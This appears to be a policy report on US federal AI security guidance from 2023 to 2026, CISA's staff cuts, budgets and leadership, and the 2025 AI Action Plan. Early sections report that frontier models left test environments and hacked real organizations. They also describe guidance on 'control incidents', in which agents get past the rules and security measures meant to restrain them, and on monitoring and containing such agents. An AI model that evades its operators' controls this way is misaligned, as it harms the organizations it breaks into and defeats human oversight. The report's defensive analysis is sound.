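The October 2026 guidance is mainly for organizations that train and test the most capable agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked real organizations.

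Accounts differ on who produced the guidance. Johnson describes CISA and NSA as leading it. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) credits NIST and CISA, in collaboration with NSA, while *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) lists all three without ranking them. NSA (2026) announced that its center was joining the others. The guidance itself, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), lists the AI center at the Commerce Department, NSA's AI center and CISA as authors, in that order, and no foreign agency. Johnson's link to the guidance appears to be wrong, since its file name refers to procedures for handling election mail. The document is on NIST's website.

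The most original part is the definition of a "control incident", an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures by which an operator limits their task or keeps humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. An attacker who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions may therefore cause a cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident.

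The paper distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's network without being instructed to causes both. One that makes an unauthorized payment may cause only a control incident. The paper also has a term for near-misses, in which nothing went wrong but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk that something would.

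The ten practices follow the stages of ordinary incident response:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organization |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; stopping the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
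| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

Most of the preparation would be familiar to a security manager. Developers should limit agents' access and network connections to what a task requires, state the task's limits clearly, rehearse their response, and have a quick way to stop an agent. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls, as security staff normally assume human intruders will.

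The agencies also want outside auditors and evaluators to take part. Johnson adds that they want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI systems alone to restrain other AI systems. That would be a considerable change from the practice Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organization METR, described to Congress in October. He said the leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this work because there was too much data for people to review.

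The agencies ask each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, "serious" incidents at different companies may not be comparable, which limits what the government can learn from the reports it asks for.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance's choice of audience leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices is coordination with affected parties, and the guidance also recommends that developers set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident. But these are tasks for the developer. The main audience does not include a hospital or small company whose network someone else's agent has entered, so such a victim would depend on the developer's cooperation or on general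 advice about intrusions.

### Attackers' AI tools

CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, describes toolkits that attackers use to have a large language model direct agents through several stages of a break-in. CISA had observed and responded to numerous incidents involving these toolkits at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organizations.

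CISA's main finding is that these tools let attackers work faster, reach more organizations and try more routes into each one, without changing the attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit. Its advice is therefore conventional: organizations should take systems off the public internet where they can, install updates promptly, use phishing-resistant login methods, restrict accounts to the access they need, and divide networks so that one break-in does not expose everything.

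A few recommendations are specific to automated attacks. CISA advises defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity and for security tools that have suddenly stopped working, and to decide in advance who may take preapproved steps to contain an attack. An organization that has to find the right manager first may lose its data to a fast attacker in the meantime.

Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, summarizes the advice as the same protections, but more urgent. That is plausible, but uncomfortable for organizations that still haven't put the basic measures in place after years of hearing about them. Attackers are now more likely to target an unpatched server that they once would have missed for lack of time.

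### What changed in the advice

The principles of 2023 and 2024 recur in the later documents. The clearest example is "least privilege", the old security rule that a user or program should have only the access it needs, which appears in the agent guide, the October practices and the November alert. The agencies also continue to treat AI security as a branch of ordinary cybersecurity. The agent guide tells organizations to fit agents into their existing security arrangements, and the October practices cite specific parts of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which was written for computer systems in general.

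The idea of secure by design has survived better than the phrase. In the archived roadmap, CISA (2025) told makers of AI systems to make secure by design a top business priority. The agent guide asks developers to build safeguards into a system's design before deployment, and the October practices mostly assign work to the companies that build and test agents. The November alert, by contrast, makes recommendations only to the organizations under attack, although the makers of products with exploitable flaws could also help address the problem.

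An organization that followed the earlier guides would therefore have little to undo. Its controls on data, access and suppliers would still be useful, but it would need to add an inventory of AI agents, limits on what they may do, and plans for stopping them.

CISA promised in its roadmap to address bias and civil rights, but neither is among the five risk categories of May 2026 or the ten practices of October. Their omission is a smaller change for the guidance than for the plan, because the three joint guides of 2023 and 2024 were already about security, and the January 2024 text did not include discrimination among its six threats. Privacy was one of those threats, and the agent guide still names privacy breaches as a possible result of misuse.

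The largest addition is guidance that treats an AI system as a possible cause of a security incident, even without an attacker. The earlier joint guides mostly treated AI as something to protect. CISA's analysis for the April 2024 DHS guidelines had already covered failures in AI design alongside attacks, but those failures were accidents, such as wrong predictions. In a control incident, an agent gets past the controls meant to restrain it, so developers have to defend against their own product.

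This goes further than the 2023 goals. When CISA announced the roadmap, it promised to assess cyber risks to the use of AI, advise infrastructure sectors, and develop recommendations for red teaming generative AI. The October practices recommend red teaming by both humans and AI systems, but to test whether an agent's controls will hold.

### "Super intelligence"

The guidance also uses a new term for current AI systems. The October practices refer throughout to "super intelligence" or "SI", and the November alert to "super intelligence (SI) agents". Readers could easily conclude that the guidance concerns some future machine, because superintelligence usually means an intellect beyond the best human minds in almost every field.

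On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with superintelligence (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It defines the new term as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. The new term can therefore apply to a simple program that predicts equipment failures.

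The order affected the names of institutions but did not rename any threat or change any security recommendation. NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the center at the Commerce Department also has "Super Intelligence" in its name. The May 2026 guide, which predates the order, uses the term "AI", while the October practices use "SI" for much the same kind of agent.

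Use of the term "super intelligence" is uneven. Giella found both it and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of several departments. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". In the November alert, CISA writes "SI" in its own sentences but links to a Canadian advisory about "AI-enabled tools".

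The new wording is mainly a nuisance for people who use the guidance. A search for "artificial intelligence" can miss the newest federal documents, and a company that works in several countries has to match two vocabularies. The change also complicates comparisons over time, because a drop in the number of federal documents about "AI" after September 2026 may only reflect the new wording. The next guide CISA writes with several allies will have to use one term or the other, or explain both.

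### How much the output proves

The publications are good evidence that the guidance continued. CISA could have dropped the subject after Biden's order was revoked, but it extended its guidance to operational technology and agents. The advice stayed consistent enough that, apart from the new vocabulary, a reader without the dates would have trouble spotting the change of administration.

These guides are much weaker evidence about CISA itself, because its name on a guide does not show how much of the work it did. For the guide to AI agents, NSA (2026) announced that it was joining Australia's cyber agency and others, which suggests that the project was originally Australian. The October guidance lists the Commerce Department's center as first author.

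Writing guides also takes fewer people than inspecting networks or helping the victims of an attack. CISA lost about a third of its staff, but the rate of publication hardly changed. The number of guides is probably a poor measure of the agency's capacity, and so weak evidence of its resilience, because a small team with active partners could keep publishing at the same rate through cuts that did serious damage elsewhere.

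The November alert is the best evidence against this doubt, because CISA wrote it in its own name and based it partly on incidents its own staff had responded to. Such work requires investigators as well as editors. The evidence is limited, though, because CISA gives no figure beyond "numerous" and was not the first to warn about these tools. The alert links to a Microsoft post of 6 November about one of them, an FBI notice that seems to date from 13 November, and British and Canadian warnings.

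CISA's name on the October practices did not mean that it had a central role in the government's wider response. About two weeks after the guidance came out, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators on AI security.

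Publishing guidance does not show that anyone followed it. In its notice of the agent guide, CISA asked readers to complete an anonymous survey. Their answers may improve the next edition, but they cannot show whether organizations removed permissions from their agents or started keeping a register of those agents. The number of guides is a generous measure of continuity, and CISA's roadmap uses the same measure.

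Voluntary advice can still have effects that do not depend on CISA's staff. Crowell & Moring expects the agent guide to inform security requirements for AI that the Department of Defense buys, because Congress told the department to draw on existing security documents as far as feasible. If that happens, some of the recommendations would become contract terms, and contracting officers would follow up on them.

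NIST has published the most definite plans for further work on incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. Areas for future work include an update of NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, resources to help model developers prepare, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. The October practices build on those general guidelines, so the next version of the practices will probably depend more on NIST's schedule than on CISA's.

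## CISA's staff, budget and leadership

CISA had 3,300 to 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,200 in June 2026, a loss of roughly a third, as most accounts have it. Figures can differ by hundreds of people because some reports count funded positions as employees or treat the effects of a temporary shutdown as permanent cuts. CISA does not seem to have published how many of its employees work on AI guidance, which would be the most useful number for this subject.

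### Where "a third" comes from

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 according to MeriTalk (2026), or 3,400 according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). By the end of May 2025 it had 2,540, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The February 2026 figure comes from the congressional testimony of Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, and the June figure comes from Markwayne Mullin, who became Secretary of Homeland Security in March 2026.

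| Date | Employees | Loss from 3,300 | Loss from 3,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 2,540 | 23% | 25% |
| February 2026 | 2,341 | 29% | 31% |
| June 2026 | about 2,200 | 33% | 35% |

The figure of "a third" was therefore slightly overstated in February 2026 but accurate by June. About 70 percent of the loss had happened by the end of May 2025, little more than four months after the inauguration.

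Some reports put the loss at a third of CISA's staff as early as mid-2025. A letter from five House Democrats, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), cites reports that nearly 1,000 people had "left or been removed from active service" by then. This wording may explain the gap, because people on paid leave before their resignations take effect have stopped working but still count as employees.

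People left CISA through voluntary departures, layoffs and reassignments, according to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who is quoted in The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. There seems to be no public breakdown of how many people left in each way.

### Positions and people

In its request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the administration proposed cutting CISA's funded positions, whether filled or vacant, from 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). The proposed cut of 1,083 positions, or 29 percent, is separate from the 29 percent of employees CISA had lost by February 2026. Of the positions to be cut, 301 were already vacant, as eSecurity Planet's *Trump's 2026 Budget Guts CISA* (2025) reported, and another 325 were to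 go through voluntary exits such as early retirement, according to CyberScoop.

Defense One (2025) reported different numbers from the same request, a fall from 3,292 "employees" to 2,324. These are probably full-time equivalents, which measure paid working time, so someone hired halfway through the year counts as half. The 3,292 figure is almost identical to the number of full-time equivalents that AFCEA, an association for government and military technology, reported from the next year's request.

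| Budget request | Funded positions | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | 3,732 to 2,649 | 3,292 to 2,324 (probably) |
| Fiscal year 2027 | 3,732 to 2,865 | 3,294 to 2,528 |

The 2027 request again measures its cuts from 3,732 positions, although CISA had only 2,341 employees before the request came out. Most of the 766 full-time posts to be cut were therefore probably empty, and cutting them did not mean that another 766 people would have to leave. The request would still have mattered, because an agency cannot refill a post that has no funding. Cybersecurity Dive nevertheless wrote that it would bring the agency "down to 2,865 employees", and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* described the cut as "another quarter of the staff", on top of the third already lost.

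### What the administration asked for and what Congress agreed

The administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $495 million for 2026. Congressional negotiators agreed in January 2026 to a smaller cut, which gave CISA $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than it had at the time. The agreement also set aside $20 million to hire for "critical positions", according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

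Congress did not pass the bill before DHS's funding ran out in February. It had passed it by 1 June, when House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Mullin about election security money that CISA had "recently" received through the bill. The administration had asked to end that funding. The January agreement is the best guide to what Congress enacted for the whole agency, though the final total may differ.

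The most widely reported proposed cut for 2027 is $707 million. Another budget document gives $361 million, and SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* suggests that the two used different starting points because DHS's 2026 budget was still unsettled. AFCEA reports a total request of $2.49 billion and a net cut of more than $385 million, which implies a starting point of almost $2.9 billion. The cut would be about $110 million if measured against the $2.6 billion in the January agreement.

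These are all requests, and it is not clear what Congress has enacted for 2027. Requested and agreed cuts can be confused in political debate. *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin spoke of a $385 million cut to CISA's budget at a Senate hearing in November 2026. Her figure matches the proposal for 2027, while the cut in the 2026 agreement was about $300 million.

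### The shutdown of early 2026

DHS had no funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026 because Congress was deadlocked over immigration enforcement, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. In such a lapse, an agency must furlough, or temporarily send home, all employees except those who protect life or property. These "excepted" employees keep working, but the agency cannot pay them until funding returns.

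Three days before the lapse, Gottumukkala testified that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees working during it. SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026) described this as "roughly 38% capacity". That figure excludes the other 1,453 employees, who would not work during the lapse but still had their jobs. Counting them, CISA had kept about 70 percent of its January 2025 workforce.

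The share of CISA's employees that DHS planned to keep at work in a shutdown rose as the agency shrank. In autumn 2025, DHS planned to keep 889 of 2,540 employees, or 35 percent. By February 2026, it planned to keep 888, which was 38 percent of the smaller workforce. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Raids to Continue as Shutdown Threatens Cyber, FEMA* still used the old total of 2,540 for the 2026 lapse, which would again give 35 percent.

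Gottumukkala told the subcommittee that CISA would do no "development of cybersecurity advice and guidance" during the lapse. The joint guide to AI agents still came out on 1 May, the day after the lapse ended, though the lapse may have delayed it. CISA's staff may have finished their part before mid-February, or Australia's cyber agency and the other partners may have continued without them.

CISA probably also lost some staff permanently because of the shutdown. Nick Andersen, who became acting director in February, told Congress in March that staffing had fallen further during the lapse, but he gave no number, according to MeriTalk. Staffing fell 6 percent, from 2,341 to about 2,200 by June. Mullin blamed the funding lapses for making the department rethink CISA, but CyberScoop pointed out that most of the staff cuts came before those lapses.

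### Hiring again

CISA changed direction in March 2026, when Andersen announced plans to hire more than 300 people. In June, Mullin told Congress that the agency should have about 2,800 employees, 600 more than it had, though he did not want to restore every lost job. The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee* (2026) reports his estimate that rebuilding would take about a year once a new director was in place.

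Mullin's planned 2,800 employees would fit within the 2,865 positions in the 2027 request, so his plan is less of a reversal than it seems. But if they all worked the whole year, they would exceed the request's 2,528 full-time equivalents, so he would eventually need more money. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said at the end of June that he was willing to work with Mullin on adding staff, but that Mullin had not yet formally asked, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026).

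By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). By late November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance, and Andersen planned at least 600 more hires (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). If the 600 are in addition to the 400, and nobody else leaves, CISA would have about 3,200 employees, close to its size in January 2025. But neither count includes people who had already started work, and CISA does not seem to have published a headcount since Mullin's.

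Andersen's hiring priorities give some indication of the help operators can expect. He told reporters in September that he was most focused on the operational, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and on regional field staff. He did not list AI as a separate priority. Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, quotes him as needing "people that can pivot from day to day". Hiring generalists is sensible for an agency with limited resources and frequent emergencies, but it is less suited to guidance such as the December 2025 guide on AI in industrial control, which depends on knowing how a particular kind of plant works.

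CISA may also find it hard to recruit. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thinks the government's treatment of its employees has made it an unattractive employer for cyber professionals (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*).

### Nearly two years of acting directors

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala, who had led South Dakota's technology bureau, joined as deputy director in May 2025 and served as acting director until February 2026. He then moved to another job at DHS, after reports that he had failed a polygraph and put sensitive government information into a public version of ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *Nick Andersen Appointed Acting Director of CISA*. Nick Andersen, who had been in charge of cybersecurity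 at the agency, replaced him.

Trump's nominee for permanent director, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after his nomination had stalled in the Senate for months. In June, Mullin promised a new nominee soon, but four months later there was still none, and Andersen was approaching the 210-day limit on his service as acting director. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that the leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee supported keeping him. A former DHS official told Starks that morale had recovered under Andersen.

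In November, Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir. CISA had by then gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A pending nomination pauses the 210-day limit, so Andersen could stay on in the meantime.

At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised senators a "gap analysis" of the agency. He doubted that more money necessarily meant more security, but said he would ask for more funding if the analysis supported it (Matishak 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Thom Tillis then planned to place holds on his nomination, which can delay a vote. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so he has little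 time to win confirmation under a Republican majority (DiMolfetta 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

The lack of a confirmed director probably affects CISA's influence in Washington more than its guidance, since an acting director can also sign guides. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director helps the agency compete for its priorities with other departments and at the White House. Geller reported in November that CISA was absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, and the vacancy may be part of the reason.

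### The people who worked on AI

Lisa Einstein, CISA's first chief AI officer, held the post for about six months. She resigned in February 2025, during the mass layoffs, after declining a deferred resignation offer that would have let her leave later on government terms. CISA had been hiring about five people for her team, but the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze stopped the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). Axios reported in May 2026 that the agency had never replaced her, and it does not seem to have announced a successor since.

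CISA created the post in August 2024 to govern its own use of AI and to make sure that infrastructure operators developed and adopted AI safely. The second purpose is close to that of the guidance. Asked about the AI office after Einstein left, a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW only that CISA had "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" working on the issue. That could mean that CISA had reasonably decided to spread AI work among its divisions, or that the office no longer existed and the spokesperson was avoiding saying so.

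CISA does not appear to have published the size of Einstein's team or how many people work on AI there now. The five planned hires suggest the team was small, so a few departures could have affected it more than the loss of hundreds of people elsewhere in the agency.

There is more information about the larger units around it, but most of it consists of proposed cuts. The 2026 request would have taken:

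- 62 percent of the budget and 127 jobs from the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which works with companies and other partners;
- 73 percent of the budget and 70 jobs from the National Risk Management Center, which assesses threats to critical infrastructure;
- $14 million from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the programme that produced the AI playbook of January 2025.

In its 2027 request, the administration proposed further savings from the collaborative, fewer regional security advisers and less training for infrastructure operators. Congress agreed to a smaller overall cut for 2026 than the administration wanted, so the units' funding fell by less than these percentages. The units may still have lost many people through resignations. Bhakta reports that the layoffs of probationary employees included members of CISA's red teams. No public figures seem to show how many people each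 unit lost.

### The argument over the cuts

The administration presents the cuts as a return to what Congress created CISA to do. Gottumukkala testified that its work was now "squarely aligned with the agency's original statutory purpose", protecting critical infrastructure. DHS described some of the programmes it wanted to cut as duplicating other work or falling outside the agency's core mission. For example, it suggested that people could use free resources instead of some of CISA's cyber training. Noem accused the agency of acting as a "ministry of truth" under Biden because of its work on election disinformation. Vought made a similar complaint, but added that CISA could be a valuable part of DHS under new management.

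This explains very little of the 2026 request. Election security accounted for 14 of the 1,083 positions to be cut and $36.7 million of the proposed reduction. The Cybersecurity Division, which protects federal networks and is about as central to the agency's mission as any other part, would have lost 204 positions and $216 million. The administration also relied heavily on voluntary exits, which are a poor way to remove duplication because employees decide who goes. Those with the best offers elsewhere, probably including AI specialists, have the most reason to leave.

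Mullin has also justified the cuts by saying that CISA can manage with fewer people if it has stronger partnerships with states and gives them some of the money it saves. According to CyberScoop, however, the administration had not proposed by June to move any of CISA's former funding to the states. By then it had also ended federal support for the center through which states share warnings about threats. State officials said the cuts to CISA had made their work harder.

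Critics argue that CISA has too few people left to help infrastructure operators prepare for attacks that use AI. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to contribute to policy discussions as it used to. An industry source said that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Axios also reported that CISA was not among the agencies given initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed the government. Access would help CISA write advice on defending against such a model.

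Many of the critics are former officials or Democrats, and some of Axios's sources are anonymous. But Republicans who oversee the agency are also concerned. Garbarino worried about the further cuts proposed for 2027. Mark Amodei, who chairs the House subcommittee that funds DHS, asked Vought how to make CISA robust and effective, "because I don't think anybody thinks we have it now". By planning to hire 600 people, Mullin also effectively admitted that the agency had become too small.

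The critics' case is also incomplete. Axios notes that some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts, and nobody seems to have published a measurement from before or after the cuts that would settle the question.

### Staff numbers and the quality of guidance

Headcount alone cannot show that CISA's AI guidance got worse. The total includes everyone from emergency communications staff to chemical safety inspectors, few of whom ever worked on AI guidance, and it excludes contractors and the partner agencies' specialists who help write the joint guides. The guidance published since January 2025 is not obviously less detailed than before, but readers cannot tell from a finished text whether more staff would have produced it sooner or caught more mistakes.

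Staff shortages at CISA are more likely to do damage after guidance is published, when organisations try to apply it. A large bank can put a guide to AI agents into practice with its own security team, but a small water utility may need someone to explain which parts apply to it. CISA's regional advisers and engagement staff could do that. In a June 2026 letter, the Democratic senator Mark Warner complained that the agency had too few staff in its regions and persistent vacancies at headquarters (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

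The five House Democrats wrote in August that "little is known" about how the staff cuts had affected CISA's programmes and services. They asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to examine how the agency's workforce and number of contractors had changed over five years, how those changes had affected its programmes, and how it plans its hiring. They did not ask about AI or published guidance, so an audit may not show who writes CISA's AI advice now or how many operators get help using it.

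## Security provisions of the 2025 AI Action Plan and their delivery

On 23 July 2025, the Trump White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which gave new backing to CISA's AI security work. CISA had already lost about a quarter of its staff by then. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 directives to federal agencies in the plan, on subjects from deregulation to worker training. Only a small share deal with AI security, but several of those closely resemble objectives in the roadmap.

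In the plan, the White House also objects that Biden's AI order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a reason for revoking it that the revoking order had not given. That objection does not apply to voluntary security advice. The advice could still be revised or repealed, though, because the plan calls for the White House budget office to work with all agencies to revise or repeal anything that unnecessarily hinders AI development, including guidance documents. CISA still listed nearly all its older guides that autumn, so the reviewers either had no objection to them or had not reached them.

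### What the White House recommended

Most of the security provisions are in the second of the plan's three parts, on infrastructure. The White House wanted DHS to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where infrastructure operators would share warnings about AI security threats. DHS was also to "issue and maintain" guidance for companies on how to fix and respond to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. Federal agencies were to share the AI vulnerabilities they knew of with companies "as appropriate", through the channels that already exist for other software flaws.

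The plan's secure-by-design recommendations concern the government's own systems. The Department of Defense was to keep refining its frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for responsible and generative AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. The plan does not define assurance, which roughly means establishing that a system does what it should and resists tampering.

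Under a separate heading on incident response, the plan said NIST was to work with industry so that response teams' standards, methods and equipment take account of AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear that teams take to the site of an incident. The plan also called for changes to CISA's playbooks for how federal agencies handle incidents and vulnerabilities. The revised playbooks would cover AI systems and require each agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute.

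CAISI had the largest role in the plan's third part, on diplomacy and security. It was to lead evaluations of the most capable ("frontier") models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, especially systems that American infrastructure might use.

A few other recommendations are less closely related to CISA's guidance. They include technical standards for high-security data centers, a Defense Department research program on controlling AI systems, and help for AI developers to protect their work from hackers and insiders.

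### Comparison with the roadmap

The table sets the main provisions beside the closest objectives in the roadmap.

| Provision of July 2025 | Responsible | Closest roadmap objective |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the White House cyber office | 3.2 Share information on AI-driven threats |
| Guidance for companies on AI vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | 2.4 Write guidance on secure AI systems |
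| Sharing AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies | No lead named; Defense, DHS and ODNI to encourage it | 2.5 Bring AI flaws into vulnerability management |
| Defense Department frameworks and toolkits | Defense, with NIST and ODNI | 2.6 Secure by design, in name only |
| Intelligence standard on AI assurance | ODNI, consulting Defense and CAISI | None |
| AI in incident response standards and equipment | NIST, including CAISI | 1.4 Incident response for CISA's own AI |
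| AI in CISA's response playbooks | No lead named | 1.4 Incident response for CISA's own AI |
| Evaluation of frontier models | CAISI, with other agencies | None |

Guidance and vulnerability sharing carried over most directly, but the plan's provisions for both are more limited. CISA had promised advice on buying, building and operating AI systems, while the plan calls only for advice on responding to flaws and threats. For vulnerabilities, CISA had named a specific database and promised a practical test of the disclosure process, whereas the plan provides only for sharing "as appropriate".

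In its roadmap, CISA addressed secure by design mainly to manufacturers. The White House kept the term in the plan, but both recommendations under that heading are about AI that defence and intelligence agencies use. Elsewhere in the plan, it calls for secure-by-design systems in all safety-critical uses of AI but makes no agency responsible for achieving this.

CISA had planned incident response procedures for its own use of AI, including ways to remedy any harm. The AI Action Plan extends incident response to federal agencies and companies, but leaves out such remedies.

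The plan's evaluation of frontier models was not in the roadmap, but the AI Safety Institute was already testing advanced models under Biden. The proposals to study adversaries' systems and to require consultation with chief AI officers during incidents are more original. CISA had not replaced its own chief AI officer, so it was badly placed to set an example of such consultation.

Several roadmap objectives have no counterpart in the plan:

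- **Joint guidance with allies (4.5).** The White House wanted allies to buy American AI and adopt American export controls. It did not mention writing security advice with them.
- **Risk assessments for infrastructure sectors (2.1 and 3.3).** The closest thing is CAISI's study of adversaries' AI, which covers a much narrower risk.
- **Limits on bias (1.5).** NIST was instead to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.
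- **AI specialists at CISA (5.2).** The plan gives priority to recruiting AI researchers, but the agencies it lists are NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies.

CISA kept co-signing guides with allies even though the plan did not encourage it. The omission of recruitment probably mattered more, because hiring depends more on funding and approval from above than co-signing a guide does.

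The plan names CISA in only one recommendation, which concerns the agency's playbooks, and CAISI in 17. These counts understate CISA's role, since DHS would naturally pass much of its own work to the agency. They still suggest that the White House thought first of CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, for AI security.

### No deadlines and no money

None of the security provisions has a deadline or a budget. The White House called them "recommended policy actions", which are weaker than the instructions in Executive Order 14110. Those instructions had dates that auditors could check. The closest the plan has to a deadline is a report by Akin Gump that White House officials expected agencies to carry it out within six to twelve months, or by late July 2026 at the latest.

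The wording, like the roadmap's, makes an audit even harder, because an agency required to "continue to refine" a toolkit or "encourage" sharing can always say that it is doing so.

The absence of public DHS guidance for companies would be good evidence that DHS had not finished it, since companies can't use guidance they can't see. The absence of a public ODNI standard would be weaker evidence, because ODNI could issue one for every intelligence agency to follow without publishing it.

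### What agencies had delivered by December 2026

The table omits the AI-ISAC, which has a longer, separate history. "Not assessed" means that this report did not check whether the work exists.

| Provision | Public action and date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for companies | Guides of December 2025, May 2026 and October 2026; alert of 30 November 2026 | Mostly done |
| Sharing known AI vulnerabilities | Presidential deadline of 1 November 2025; clearinghouse ordered on 2 June 2026 | Ordered; results unclear |
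| Defense Department frameworks and toolkits | – | Not assessed |
| Intelligence standard on AI assurance | – | Not assessed |
| AI in incident response standards | Workshop of 14 May 2026; practices of 16 October; workshop report announced on 2 November | Partly done |
| CISA's response playbooks | No AI revision apparent | Probably not done |
| Evaluation of frontier models | Voluntary framework ordered on 2 June 2026 | Extended by order; evaluations not assessed |

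#### Guidance for companies

CISA is part of DHS, so its guides count towards the department's task, though on a strict reading they fit it less well. CISA wrote the three guides with other agencies, and the November alert, which it wrote alone, covers attackers who use AI to exploit ordinary software flaws.

Whether that alert fulfills the recommendation depends on what "AI-specific threats" means. Cybersecurity Dive took the recommendation to include advice on countering hackers' use of AI, and on that reading the alert is what the White House asked for. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents the alert as a response to increasingly widespread AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure. DHS does not seem to have published a guide mainly about repairing AI systems themselves, such as what a company should do after discovering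 that someone has poisoned its model.

These documents are also hard to credit to the plan. CISA had been writing such guides since 2023, including one published two months before the plan appeared, and would probably have continued without it.

#### Sharing vulnerabilities

In his June 2025 cybersecurity order, Trump had already set a deadline of 1 November for handling AI flaws through existing channels. The plan adds little to that order, which it refers to and encourages agencies to carry out responsibly. Agencies can share a flaw privately with the company that has to fix it, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that they failed to carry out the order.

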